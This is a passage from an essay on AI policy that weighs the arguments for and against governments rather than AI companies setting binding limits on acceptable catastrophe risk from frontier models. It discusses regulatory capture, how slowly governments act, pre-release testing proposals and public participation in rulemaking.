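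An official who earns nothing from a release has less reason than the developer to set a loose limit. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition argued that companies' voluntary openness will keep falling short without such standards.

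A public limit could also apply to every developer, so that none could use a careless competitor as an excuse. This may be why some companies want regulation. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for government safety standards and compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. But large companies can afford such tests more easily than small rivals can, so Microsoft's support doesn't show that the rules would be strict.

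### The case against

Regulators know less about the models than developers do. Singer and colleagues warn that acting too early could lock in rules that don't work, while waiting could leave people unprotected. A hazard scale written in six months might focus on the wrong abilities. These are serious objections to having officials write detailed technical requirements. They are weaker objections to having officials choose the acceptable probability of harm, because working at an AI lab doesn't make someone better at deciding how much danger the public should face.

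Governments also act slowly. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month delay the Act's biggest problem. Europe postponed its high-risk rules before they took effect. A limit expressed as a probability might stay useful longer than one tied to particular tests, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster means the same thing whatever the technology.

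Regulators may come to depend on the companies they regulate, a problem known as capture. A verifier paid by a developer could lose the contract for being too strict. ARI's *Governing Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) therefore proposes government examiners at first, and private verifiers only once the market for them is strong enough to resist capture. Experts are also scarce, so companies and regulators will often draw on the same people. Of those who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third now works for the state office that receives California's incident reports, though these moves don't make their advice biased.

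A government may also want faster development than the public does. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, reports that President Trump said in China that the United States opposed "anything to control" the technology. She also notes that the government's AI testing centre is part of the Commerce Department. Officials who want to beat other countries in AI could set a limit as loose as a company's own. That limit would also determine how much risk people in other countries face, and they can't vote against those officials. The British committee observes that most of the firms building the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction.

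Regulators might instead be too cautious, as critics say the FDA has been with new drugs. In the invented release example, society could expect to gain about $50 billion from a model with a 0.05% risk of catastrophe. A regulator that allowed only 0.01% would block it. A published limit would at least let people argue about that loss, which is harder when officials decide case by case without explaining their standard.

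Having the government choose also doesn't guarantee the people exposed to the risk a part in the choice. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the department would have to follow the usual federal rulemaking procedure of publishing a draft and considering comments from anyone who sends them. A pedestrian or a pensioner could comment, but companies with full-time lawyers would probably send the most detailed comments. The department wouldn't have to ask a representative sample of the public how much risk they would accept.
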